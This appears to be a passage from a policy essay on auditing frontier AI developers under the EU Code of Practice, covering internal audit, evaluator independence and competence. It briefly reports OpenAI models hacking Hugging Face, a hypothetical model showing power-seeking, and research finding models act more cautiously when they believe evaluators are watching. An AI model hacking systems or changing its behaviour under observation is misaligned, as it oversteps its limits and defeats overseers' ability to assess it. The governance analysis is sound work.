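These responsibilities closely match the Three Lines Model, a scheme for organising risk management published by the Institute of Internal Auditors. As Schuett (2023) describes it in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, the first line makes the product and is responsible for managing its risks. The second line gives the first line expert help, monitors it and challenges it. The third line is internal audit, a team that takes no part in the company's core operations and reports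 directly to the board, usually to its audit committee.

At the invented developer, the training team would run the tests as the first line. A risk team in the second line would track training computation and warn when a round of tests was due. Internal audit would later compare the training log with Rule 1 and tell the board what it found.

Boards need the third line because their non-executive members work part-time and depend on executives for information. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's account of how large the risks are.

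The drafters gradually loosened the requirements for the third line. In the second draft, the indicators for larger companies named the Three Lines Model and included an internal audit team reporting directly to the board members who oversee risk. The third draft offered several ways to meet the commitment. One was to adopt the Three Lines Model, and another included an internal audit team that was organisationally independent of the executives and followed professional best practice. The final text accepts an internal audit function "or equivalent" and requires only that internal assurance be "appropriate".

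Measure 8.1 also defines assurance as concerning the adequacy of a company's processes and does not mention adherence. A large signatory could therefore probably leave the adherence check to its risk team, even though that team helped run the testing schedule it would be checking. Under the Three Lines Model, this would be a second-line check with no third-line review.

Smaller companies have lighter duties. The third draft defined a small or medium-sized enterprise as one with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover below €50 million or a balance sheet below €43 million. The final Code extends the concessions to somewhat larger firms, which it calls small mid-caps. In these companies:

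- a single board member can oversee risk, in place of a committee;
- one executive supports and monitors the work on risk, and the text does not clearly bar that person from also running research;
- the board itself periodically assesses the company's processes, for example by approving the assessment under Measure 1.3, and no internal audit team is needed.

It would be unreasonable to expect a company of 40 people to have an audit department. However, a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is, and in a small company the people who approve the assessment are more likely to have taken part in the decisions it covers. The Code partly accounts for this by still requiring the arrangements to be appropriate for the risks from the company's models.

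### The case for internal audit

Schuett gives three reasons why AI developers need internal audit: it can find ineffective risk management, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. The first includes checking whether the company follows its framework. The versions of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks that he examined all contained commitments to pause if safeguards were inadequate. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that the safeguards are adequate, and they might follow the framework only superficially. Auditors could detect this by attending meetings, interviewing staff and reading documents.

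The same pressure affects the tests. The people who test a model during training are often also building it, and they may play down a worrying result without meaning to. Schuett suggests that auditors sit in on discussions of results and challenge biased interpretations. They could also examine how the company chooses its tests, since a company can avoid finding a dangerous ability by not testing for it.

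Internal audit could also help employees who want to report a problem. Schuett imagines an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, while the head of research wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to the auditors, who do not answer to the head of research.

The evidence that internal audit helps comes from other industries, where studies have linked it with stronger financial controls and better fraud prevention. Well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors, so the link does not prove that auditors cause the improvement. The evidence also seems more relevant to adherence than to adequacy, because comparing a log with a rule is ordinary audit work, while judging whether a test would reveal a dangerous ability requires skills that few auditors have. Schuett acknowledges that the benefits depend on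 whether individual auditors can recognise bad practice. He also warns that internal audit slows work down and that senior managers can capture it.

Schuett wrote that the leading developers did not seem to have an internal audit function, though he noted that they might have one under another name or might not have disclosed it. He used public information from 2024 and earlier. This evidence is too old to show which companies have an internal audit function in 2026, especially as the Code has since given signatories a reason to create one.

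Internal audit is standard in listed companies, according to Gomez and colleagues, so Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company very probably have it in some form. But a team that audits the accounts may not audit the safety framework. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that assurance of any kind covered developers' compliance with their frameworks. Finding out whether a particular company's auditors check this would require seeing its audit plan, the list of audits approved by the board, usually for the next 12 months.

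### Can employees judge their employer?

In-house auditors may go easy on the company that pays them, and those who used to work on its safety or training teams may have to judge procedures they wrote themselves. Outsiders also have little reason to trust findings they never see. Gomez and colleagues report the complaint that in-house auditing is "marking one's own homework" and discuss several ways to deal with it.

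The usual way to protect internal auditors is to have them report to the board and to keep their rewards separate from the development and release of models. This stops the head of research from cutting an auditor's bonus, but it gives little protection if the board is as eager for a launch as the executives and doesn't want to hear bad news. Auditors who own shares in the company may also still profit from the launch.

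Banking supervisors recommend a cooling-off period before people audit controls they helped to design. This would be harder for AI companies because few people understand both auditing and dangerous-capability tests. If five employees have the right skills and four of them built the current tests, a two-year cooling-off period would leave only one who could audit those tests.

A company can also hire outsiders for part of the work, which is called co-sourcing. Its own head of audit plans the work and reports to the board, and outside specialists are hired for particular audits. The most sensitive material can stay with the internal team, while the specialists work from answers to detailed questions. Gomez and colleagues think this offers the best balance of independence, technical skill and security, although it takes more coordination.

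Outsourcing the whole function is quicker to set up and looks more independent. However, the company has to share more secrets with outsiders, who know less about how it works and may want to sell it other services. A company can change its arrangement as it grows. Monzo, a British bank, began with a fully outsourced function in 2018, moved to co-sourcing and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

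The Code includes provisions meant to make it easier for employees to speak freely. Measure 8.3 commits signatories to promoting a healthy risk culture. Its examples include giving risk staff enough independence, running anonymous surveys on whether people feel able to raise concerns, and not retaliating against those who report risks to the authorities. Because these are only examples, a company could omit any one of them and still claim to have met the measure.

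How much the objection matters depends on the rule. The invented developer's lapse under Rule 1 is recorded in its training log, and an auditor could hide it only by leaving out the figures. If a rule required "sufficient" safeguards, a friendly auditor could reach a favourable conclusion without falsifying anything. Precise rules therefore make self-assessment more trustworthy. The replies above are weaker for vague rules and for convincing people outside the company, who still have to take its word for what its auditors found.

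### A worked assessment

Suppose the invented developer's internal auditors carry out the assessment due by 1 March 2027. They check each of the four rules against the records:

| Rule | Evidence | Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the tests at each fourfold growth in training computation | Training log and dated test results, showing tests at 2 × 10^25 and 1 × 10^26 operations | Broken: computation grew fivefold between tests | Make the training software pause at the trigger point until the test results are in; check other models for the same fault |
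| 2. Filters block at least 95% of a set of attack prompts | Full results, showing that the filters blocked 384 of 400 prompts | Met as written: 96% | None for adherence; refer doubts about the prompts to the adequacy assessment |
| 3. Keep weights on registered machines only | Register of machines and storage logs, with the logs for 3 to 16 January 2026 missing | No breach found, but no conclusion for those two weeks | Interview staff who had access; keep a second copy of the logs |
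| 4. A board committee approves each release after reading the Model Report | Committee minutes and emails, showing that members received the report on 20 February 2026 and approved the release on 26 February | Met, as far as the records show | None |

The auditors also need to find out why the developer broke Rule 1, because the remedy depends on the reason. Suppose they learn from interviews that the testers had booked the second round by calendar date, and that training sped up when new chips arrived. An automatic pause would solve that problem, while telling the testers to be more careful probably would not. If a manager had instead told the testers to wait because a pause would delay the launch, the board would need to deal with the manager as well.

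The filters narrowly met Rule 2, stopping 384 of the 400 prompts when they needed to stop 380. The auditors should confirm that the testers tried no other prompts. If the testers had tried 410 and left out ten that got through, the true rate would be 384 out of 410, or 93.7%, and the developer would have broken the rule.

Even if the 96% was measured honestly, the filters might stop fewer than 95% of attacks in general. If the 400 prompts were a random sample of possible attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate would run from about 93.6% to 97.5%. But Rule 2 concerns the filters' performance on a set of prompts, so this uncertainty bears on whether the rule is adequate, not on whether the developer followed it.

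For Rule 3, the auditors should not treat missing evidence as evidence of compliance. Gomez and colleagues explain that, under the profession's standards, auditors without enough access to evidence can offer only limited assurance and should explain how the gap affects their conclusions. Reporting only "no breach found" would hide the two weeks for which nobody knows where the weights were.

Rule 4 has a different weakness, which is that the minutes show that the committee received the report before approving the release, but not that anyone read it. Auditors could ask the members what they discussed. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a large data breach in 2017. It had documented policies for handling incidents and a register of its risks, but had left known security flaws unpatched.

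The four rules also need checks at different intervals. Gomez and colleagues consider yearly audits suitable for matters that change slowly, such as how a board makes decisions, so Rule 4 could wait for the annual assessment. New ways of getting past filters appear quickly, which is a reason to audit Rule 2 more often. Rules 1 and 3 depend on logs that software can read, so the developer could check them continuously. A simple program that compared training computation with the last test would have flagged the lapse on 15 November 2025, the day it began. Auditors would still have to check occasionally that the program worked.

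### Whether the AI Office receives the assessment

The final Code does not require a company to send this assessment to the AI Office. The second draft required signatories to send their adequacy assessments within five business days of confirming them, but they only had to document their adherence assessments and provide them on request. The third draft kept the duty to send adequacy assessments, which by then included the forecast of future adherence. Under the final text, signatories must notify the AI Office of their framework and its updates (Measure 1.4) and of their Model Report and its updates (Measure 7.7).

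The AI Office can still ask to see a company's assessment under Measure 1.3. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of their processes, measures and key decisions on risk, so that they can show on request that they have adhered to the Code. The assessment is hard to leave out of those records, because it is the obvious proof that the company did one. The Commission has also had legal powers to demand information since August 2026.

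Some secrecy may make the assessments more honest, since employees might write less frankly if every admission went straight to a regulator. But the AI Office has to know what to ask for, and a company that has found a serious breach has little reason to draw attention to it. Requiring companies to send the AI Office a short list of the breaches they found and their remedies would avoid most of the paperwork and keep internal discussion private.

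As things stand, the invented developer could record its nine-day lapse, fix the training software and tell nobody outside the company. The AI Office might notice the gap between tests if the Model Report gave the training computation for each round. It would find out about the lapse if the developer amended Rule 1 in response, because the developer would have to send it the new version and explain what had changed and why.

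## What makes an assessor independent

An outsider's assessment is worth more than a company's own only if the outsider can report bad news without suffering for it. A developer can punish an assessor it dislikes by hiring someone else next year, withholding access to its next model, or rejecting the assessor's staff when they apply for jobs.

These pressures matter more as the market for assessments grows. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (CalMatters, 2026) described a push for mandatory audits in California and dozens of countries. In December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that AI companies had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by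 the end of the month. *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (The Business Index, 2026) observed that the companies under assessment pay for the assessments.

### The Code's definition

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories, with some exceptions, to have "independent external" evaluators test their models. The glossary defines these evaluators as people or organisations with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. They must also be free from the signatory's control when they reach conclusions or make recommendations. The same definition applies to outside security reviewers.

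The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required only "sufficient levels of independence", which allows for degrees. The final wording sounds absolute, although a small tie may not count as dependence. However, the second draft protected evaluators better, with commitments that they could report their results independently and that the provider would not retaliate, for instance by restricting their access to models. The final appendix on outside testing contains neither commitment. The second draft also accepted any assessor the AI Office had recognised, whereas the final appendix leaves signatories to judge whether an evaluator qualifies.

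Financial dependence presumably means needing the provider's money. The glossary gives no threshold, and it does not mention fees, donations or shares.

Operational dependence is harder to define, because nobody can test a closed model without some help from its owner. In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with questions that Google could not see. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that the test ran in a sealed environment on Google's cloud, and that Google's services signed the report confirming which code was running there. AVERI therefore relied partly on Google for proof that Google had not interfered. If that counted as operational dependence, hardly any evaluator of a closed model would qualify as independent. The clause makes more sense if it means reliance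 beyond the access and support that the Code requires providers to give.

An assessor would lack management independence if the provider appointed or directed the people who run it. An internal audit team therefore does not qualify as independent, and specialists brought in to work under the provider's own head of audit probably do not either.

The Code mentions subsidiaries and associates, which stops providers from paying an evaluator through another company they own. It does not define "associate", which in accounting usually means a company in which another company holds a large minority stake. Neither word naturally covers the provider's own shareholders or executives.

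An evaluator must be free from control even when no payment is involved. It must also have contractual safeguards and a suitable conflict-of-interest policy, because the glossary treats whatever follows the word "including" as a minimum. The definition protects the evaluator's conclusions and recommendations but does not mention the choice of questions. In August 2026 three researchers published a review for METR, a non-profit evaluator, of the incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. According to MINT Research, the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training. An evaluator in that position is free to reach its own conclusions about the incident but has no findings to report about the cause.

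Publication raises a similar problem. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish their findings. Anthropic would keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes two sceptics. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks reserving that right from the start concedes too much. He also expects evaluators who have a desk at the company and an invitation to Friday drinks to find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". The Code's definition does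 not cover friendship, and a conflict-of-interest policy can do little about it except limit how long each evaluator stays.

Some people use "independence" in a much narrower sense. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says outside assessments can add "robust methodological independence", which an evaluator could have by designing its own tests, even if all its income came from the developer.

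### Applying the definition

A government institute meets the Code's definition of independence most easily. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It does not need a provider's money or answer to a provider's managers. It might still be lenient with a domestic developer that its ministers want to protect, but the Code's definition covers only independence from the signatory. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets a higher standard, under which auditors must be free from both political and commercial influence.

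Suppose an audit firm earns $300,000 for assessing a developer and $3 million for advising it. The Code does not ban side business, but its financial clause is not limited to assessment fees, so the relevant sum is $3.3 million. A firm with $6 million in income depends on this client, while one with $6 billion does not. Even in the larger firm, the partner in charge may owe most of her bonus to the client, and the definition leaves unclear whether the test applies to the firm or to her. Advice also creates a conflict unrelated to money, because a firm that helped to write a framework would later be assessing its own work. Whether the Code prevents this depends on what counts as a "suitable" conflict-of-interest policy.

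AVERI is an example of an evaluator that takes no fee but needs access. It refuses cash from the leading developers and their executives but accepts free credits for using models from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These credits have a cash value, so a strict reader could call them financial support. But as Fortune (2026) noted when AVERI launched, the Code calls for providers to give external evaluators free access, and it would make little sense for that access to disqualify the evaluators who receive it. The Code therefore seems to let independent evaluators accept free access, though the access still gives the developer leverage. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their findings to keep good relations with a company whose next model they hope to test.

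The definition is least clear about non-profit evaluators that depend on the developer's investors. Suppose a donor who owns a large stake in a developer also provides 60% of an evaluator's budget. The donor is neither the signatory nor one of its subsidiaries, and is probably not an associate. Read literally, the definition therefore counts the evaluator as independent, subject to the evaluator's conflict-of-interest policy.

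The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organisations, published a letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the Forum's members belong to a network that grew on money from effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund much of the work on risks from AI. He also points to overlapping boards and to people who have moved between developers, donors and evaluators. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported similar attacks on evaluators' ties to the movement. These ties do not show which way an evaluator would lean. A donor who is worried about AI might welcome alarming results, while one who owns shares in a developer might not. The Code's definition covers only influence from the provider, so neither donor's influence would count.

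The last case is a former employee who still holds shares. If she works alone, she is the evaluator, and shares that make up much of her wealth look like financial dependence on the company. If she works for an evaluation firm, the firm is the evaluator, and the definition does not mention its staff. Her interest could be substantial. If she held $2 million in shares, a finding that lowered the price by 5% would cost her $100,000. She may also be unable to sell, because AI companies' staff usually cannot cash out their shares for some time (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*).

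Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake in the company from leading its audit. Others on the team could hold shares if they disclosed them, because excluding every shareholder might leave too few experts. A recent employee could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a leader in name only might then sign off on work the subcontractor had done, and suggest requiring leaders to sign their findings personally.

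### Whether an ordinary fee is financial dependence

The Code does not directly address whether charging a company a fee makes an evaluator dependent on it, although this question affects more evaluators than any of the cases above. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges companies for its services to avoid subsidising private actors, and that it has strict safeguards for its independence. If any fee creates dependence, FAR.AI could not serve as an independent evaluator for a company that pays it.

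The Code's wording favours a more lenient reading. Being paid by a company does not in itself make an evaluator dependent on it, just as a shop does not depend on each of its customers. The Code also refers to signatories "appointing" and "engaging" external evaluators, which are the usual words for hiring someone, and requires signatories to give them adequate resources, including computation and engineering support. The drafters evidently did not expect evaluators to refuse everything of value from the signatory.

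On the other hand, the Code's measures must be read in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. An evaluator that expects to lose next year's contract if it reports a failure serves that purpose badly, even if the contract is an ordinary one. The drafters also replaced "sufficient" independence in an earlier draft with "no" dependence in the definition, so they seem to have wanted a stricter standard.

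A fee is probably acceptable if the evaluator could afford to lose it. Brundage and colleagues report that regulators in other fields often set the threshold at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees from one client. They doubt that AI evaluators could meet either figure, because there are so few leading developers. An evaluator whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least ten of them to stay within 10%, and seven to stay within 15%. With only five, it would get 20% of its income from each. It could lower that share by also working for banks or hospitals, but this would take its specialists away from the most dangerous models.

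A strict reading could also reduce outside testing. If a signatory searches properly and cannot appoint a qualified independent evaluator, the Code lets it go ahead without one, as long as it accounts for the additional uncertainty. So if the AI Office ruled that every fee created dependence, and nobody found another way to pay evaluators, some models would probably get no outside testing.

### The argument against payment by the client

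Even if the Code permits fees, they may be a bad idea. The argument against them runs as follows:

1. The developer chooses its assessor and pays the fee.
2. The assessor wants the developer to hire it again.
3. A developer is less likely to rehire an assessor that reports failures.
4. The assessor therefore gains from being lenient.
5. Outsiders usually cannot tell a lenient assessment from an honest one.
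6. Some assessors will therefore be lenient, and outsiders will trust them anyway.

AI developers normally choose and pay their own assessors, and new laws may entrench this practice. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises several recent American proposals for licensed private verifiers because developers would typically select and pay the organisation that certifies them.

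A non-profit with secure donations could afford to lose a developer as a client, but it would still want access to the developer's next model. That can put it under the same pressure to please the developer as an assessor seeking repeat business, even if it charges no fee.

A developer might prefer a strict assessor if customers, insurers or regulators read the reports closely and know the assessors' reputations, because a certificate from an assessor that passes everybody would carry little weight with them. Even then, the developer benefits most from an assessor that is known for being strict but makes an exception for that developer. If the law merely requires a certificate, the developer can use the cheapest and most lenient assessor.

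Professional pride might lead assessors to resist the temptation to favour the developer that pays them, and contracts can ensure that the fee does not depend on the result. Neither removes the hope of being rehired, and evidence from finance suggests that such hopes affect judgement. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

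Outsiders can sometimes expose a lenient assessor by testing the model themselves. If an assessor reported that a public model's filters were nearly unbreakable and a student broke them the next day, the assessor's reputation would suffer. But outsiders cannot retest a model that only the company's staff can use, and they cannot read its training logs. The argument is therefore strongest for models still in development and for checks of whether a company followed its framework.

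The argument is sound enough to justify a change, but the pressure on the assessor comes more from the developer's power to choose the assessor than from the payment itself. If someone else chose the assessor and fixed the fee in advance, the developer could pay without being able to reward leniency.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested such a change in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law has required heavily polluting factories to commission yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The safeguards on paper were that no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and that the regulator could withdraw the licence of any auditor that filed false reports.

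The reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, but a complete set of measurements would have cost a typical plant roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and ran through the audits for 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

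- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not when they would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

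To measure how honest auditors were under the old rules, the researchers also ordered unannounced back-checks at some of the other plants.

Under the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. The results were worse for particulates, a harmful air pollutant. Auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit when the true figure was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. They placed nearly three-quarters of plants just below the limit, where only 19% belonged.

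The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year and reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The new rules also reduced the factories' average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Gujarat's government adopted the reforms in January 2015.

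The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who expects no back-checks can take both the higher fee and a bribe. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. Some evidence, though not from random assignment, suggests that the accuracy bonus helped on its own.

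### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution in their paper that the findings may not apply to other sectors, but in the summary they say it is reasonable to assume that adapted versions of the reforms would produce similar results elsewhere. The incentive they studied is also present in AI, where developers choose and pay many of their assessors, but several features of the experiment have no close match there.

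The back-check is the most important of these. A pollution reading has a true value, and a second team can measure it at the same chimney with the same instruments. Suppose an assessor finds that the invented developer's filters block 96% of attack prompts, and a second team finds 88%. The assessor may have been lenient, but the second team may have been more skilled, or the developer may have changed the filters in between. Paying assessors for agreement could push them towards the same conventional tests and away from the unusual attacks most worth finding.

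Back-checks would work better for outside reviews of whether a company followed its rules than for tests of what a model can do, because two auditors reviewing the same records should reach the same answer. The evidence from Gujarat is therefore more relevant to those reviews than to capability tests.

Scale is another difference. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the whole field of AI safety evaluation probably employs a few hundred people, mostly at a handful of organisations. If ten developers each had two assessments a year, a 20% back-check rate would cover only four assessments, too few to rank assessors by accuracy. Regulators would have to repeat a much larger share. Random assignment also achieves little when only two organisations can do the work.

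The factories responded because they feared the regulator. In the year before the experiment, it had penalized nearly 10% of plants by cutting off their water or electricity for some time. Making reports about AI developers more honest would have less effect if no one acted on them.

Finally, the 29% figure cannot be used to estimate how common false reports are in AI. Gujarat's auditors competed to sell cheap paperwork that the regulator barely read, whereas many AI evaluators are researchers who care about the risks and publish their methods. The experiment is good evidence that the way auditors are chosen and paid can corrupt an audit market, and that changing it can repair the market, but it does not show that AI assessors are already corrupt. The AI assessment market is still young, though, and may yet develop the price competition that corrupted auditing in Gujarat.

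### Remedies and their costs

The remedies differ in whether they take away the developer's power to choose its assessor, its role in paying, or neither:

| Remedy | Does the developer choose the assessor? | Does it pay the assessor directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | No | No |
| Assignment by a regulator | No | It can, if the fee is fixed |
| Rotation | Yes, with a time limit | Yes |
| Ban on side business | Yes | Yes, for assessments only |
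| Public assessor | No | No |
| Compulsory insurance | Not if the insurer chooses | No, the insurer pays out of premiums |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each developer would contribute about 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI. For companies that invest between $19 billion and $100 billion, this comes to roughly $10 million to $50 million each, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. The cost is therefore not a serious obstacle, but control of the fund might be. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run it, but they suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own body, provide the initial money. If contributions were voluntary, a company could also leave after a bad report.

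Having a regulator assign assessors is the remedy closest to the Gujarat experiment. Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher who runs AVERI, has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select", MINT Research reports. The regulator would have to know which assessors are competent, and developers would have to show their secrets to people they had not chosen. A limited right of refusal would ease the worry about secrets, for example by letting a developer reject one name out of three if it gave written reasons. The EU would also need to change the Code, which lets signatories appoint their own assessors.

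Koivula and Tlaie also favour rotating assessors, as Britain requires for the auditors of listed companies. Each new assessor has to spend time learning how the developer works, which is a drawback when few people have the skills. Rotation alone is of doubtful benefit, since false reporting was widespread in Gujarat despite a three-year limit on how long an auditor could keep a client. An auditor who must soon give up one client still wants the next one to expect leniency. Three former heads of the US financial markets regulator supported compulsory rotation in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it.

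Bans on auditors selling other services to the companies they audit became popular after the collapse of Enron, an American energy company that had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions in consulting fees. US law now restricts such sales, and Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between AI audits and consulting. A ban costs the public almost nothing, but it deprives small evaluators of income and may make them more dependent on their assessment fees. It would not have helped much in Gujarat, where the conflict of interest came from the audit fee.

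Using public assessors removes the commercial conflict. The second draft of the Code would have allowed the AI Office or other government bodies to carry out assessments, and the civil-society groups behind the open letter want the EU to build its own capacity to verify developers' claims. Taxpayers would pay for this unless the government recovered the cost through a levy on developers. The UK institute's £66 million a year is a rough guide to the cost, though it also covers research. Governments have trouble matching the industry's salaries, and Brundage and colleagues argue against relying on governments alone for expertise and speed.

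AI Frontiers argues for compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers have their own money at stake when they judge a developer's risks. Brundage and colleagues also think that having insurers pay for assessments deserves particular attention, although they do not recommend any one model. But an insurer has a financial stake in losses only up to its policy limit. With a limit of $1 billion, it would lose the same amount from a $1 billion accident as from a $100 billion catastrophe, yet frameworks exist mainly to prevent such catastrophes. Koivula and Tlaie also expect the global scale of the risks to make insurance difficult.

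Assigning assessors to developers at a fixed fee, with frequent back-checks on matters of record, has the best evidence behind it. A pooled fund could achieve much the same if developers did not control it. Rotation and bans on side business are useful additions, but they don't remove the main incentive, which comes from being paid by the client. Brundage and colleagues wanted to see progress towards alternatives to client payment by the end of 2026, before it became standard in the industry. AI companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, and how those auditors are paid will be an early sign of whether it already has.

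Even if someone else paid the assessor, it would still depend on the developer for access to the next model. To end that dependence, the assessor needs a right to access that does not rest on the developer's goodwill, such as a contract covering several future models or a legal duty on the developer. The second draft's ban on retaliation would have given evaluators part of that protection.

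## What makes an assessor competent

Even a fully independent assessor can miss a serious problem. For example, the weaker groups that OpenAI hired to attack GPT-5.3-Codex missed universal jailbreaks that others found.

The first draft of the Code did not define competence, leaving open what makes a third-party evaluator "appropriate" and how the Code should allow for the industry's immaturity.

### The criteria in the Code

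The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* let assessors qualify either by being recognised by the AI Office or by meeting four criteria: significant expertise in the risk, skill and experience in testing models "if relevant", security good enough for the access they received, and sufficient independence. A provider that chose an assessor the AI Office had not recognised would have to justify the choice in the Model Report. The drafters' notes mention an AI Office list of recognised assessors and say that assessors need not be based in the EU, so American and British organisations could also qualify.

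The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has no recognition route. Independence has its own definition, and Appendix 3.5 sets three further requirements for an "adequately qualified" evaluator:

- significant expertise in the risk, together with technical skill and experience in evaluating models;
- appropriate information security protocols, both internal and external;
- an agreement to protect commercially confidential information, if the evaluator needs to see any.

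The final appendix drops the words "if relevant". Under the second draft, outsiders could carry out any relevant part of the risk assessment, so a scientist who only examined scenarios of how harm might happen could qualify. The final appendix covers only model evaluations, and everyone who qualifies under it must know how to run them. It sets no standard of competence for checking whether a company followed its framework.

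The signatory's judgement of whether an evaluator meets these requirements can affect the assessment itself as well as who gets hired. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers may adjust the timing and depth of an outside assessment to the assessor's qualifications. This is sensible if the developer judges fairly, but it could also use the assessor's qualifications to justify showing less to one it finds difficult.

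### What the qualifications measure

Appendix 3.4 of the Code describes the teams that evaluate models, whether they work for the company or not. A team must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk. The Code gives three indications that someone has one or the other:

- a doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent experience, relevant to the risk;
- having designed an evaluation method for the risk that is published, and either peer-reviewed or widely used;
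- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

Degrees and years of experience are easy to check, but they are weak evidence that someone can find out what a model can do. A virologist may have a doctorate and 20 years in a laboratory without knowing how to get a model to answer questions it tends to refuse. Having designed a widely used test is better evidence, because other researchers have had the chance to find its faults. But a test from 2024 may be too easy for current models to separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

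Appendix 3.2 of the Code sets a more useful standard by requiring evaluators to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse the model. Because this standard concerns performance, a team with excellent qualifications could still fail to meet it.

The skills an assessor needs also change. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported that models behave differently depending on who they believe is talking to them. According to Krywko, the team kept the tasks the same and changed only the identity presented to the model. The effects were small on average, but models that believed they were talking to an AI company's employees tended to answer more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Evaluators now have to consider whether a model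 is being careful because it has recognised them as evaluators. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that the field does not really know how to solve this.

A practical examination would measure skill more directly. An examiner could plant ten weaknesses in a model and give each team of applicants the same amount of time to find them. Finding nine would be much stronger evidence of skill than a list of publications. A team that found only two should probably not test models for biological risks. The examiner would have to plant new weaknesses each time, and a test with only ten can't show whether a team that finds eight is more skilled than one that finds seven.

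### Security and confidentiality

The security requirement guards against theft from the evaluator, while the confidentiality agreement restricts the evaluator itself. How much security is "appropriate" presumably depends on what the evaluator holds. Someone who tests a model through an ordinary online interface never has the weights, but may have transcripts in which the model explains how to make a pathogen. An evaluator who could read or alter unreleased weights needs far stronger protection, and the Code requires background checks on contractors with such access.

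Few outsiders have had that kind of access. The Future of Life Institute (2026) wrote that external evaluators typically work through an interface and cannot examine a model's weights or internal activity. A developer may refuse deep access to a team that has never had it, which would keep the team from gaining the required experience.

Any evaluator can meet the confidentiality requirement by signing an agreement, but that agreement may later stop it from proving its competence. A team whose best work is secret can show little more than a team that has done none. The AI Office has noticed this problem. In November 2026, the European Commission asked in its *Call for participants* for a workshop on evaluators who work inside companies how to count work that evaluators cannot make public.

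### Testing a model and checking a company

*Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a forum post, points out that many different activities go by that name. In assessing whether a company follows its framework, the most important difference is between testing a model and gathering evidence about what the company did.

A tester has to write attacks, build tools that let the model perform as well as it can, and distinguish a model that cannot do something from one that will not. A reviewer of the company's conduct has to choose which records to sample, interview staff separately, trace a decision through minutes and emails, and notice when two weeks of logs are missing. People who are good at one of these jobs often have no training in the other.

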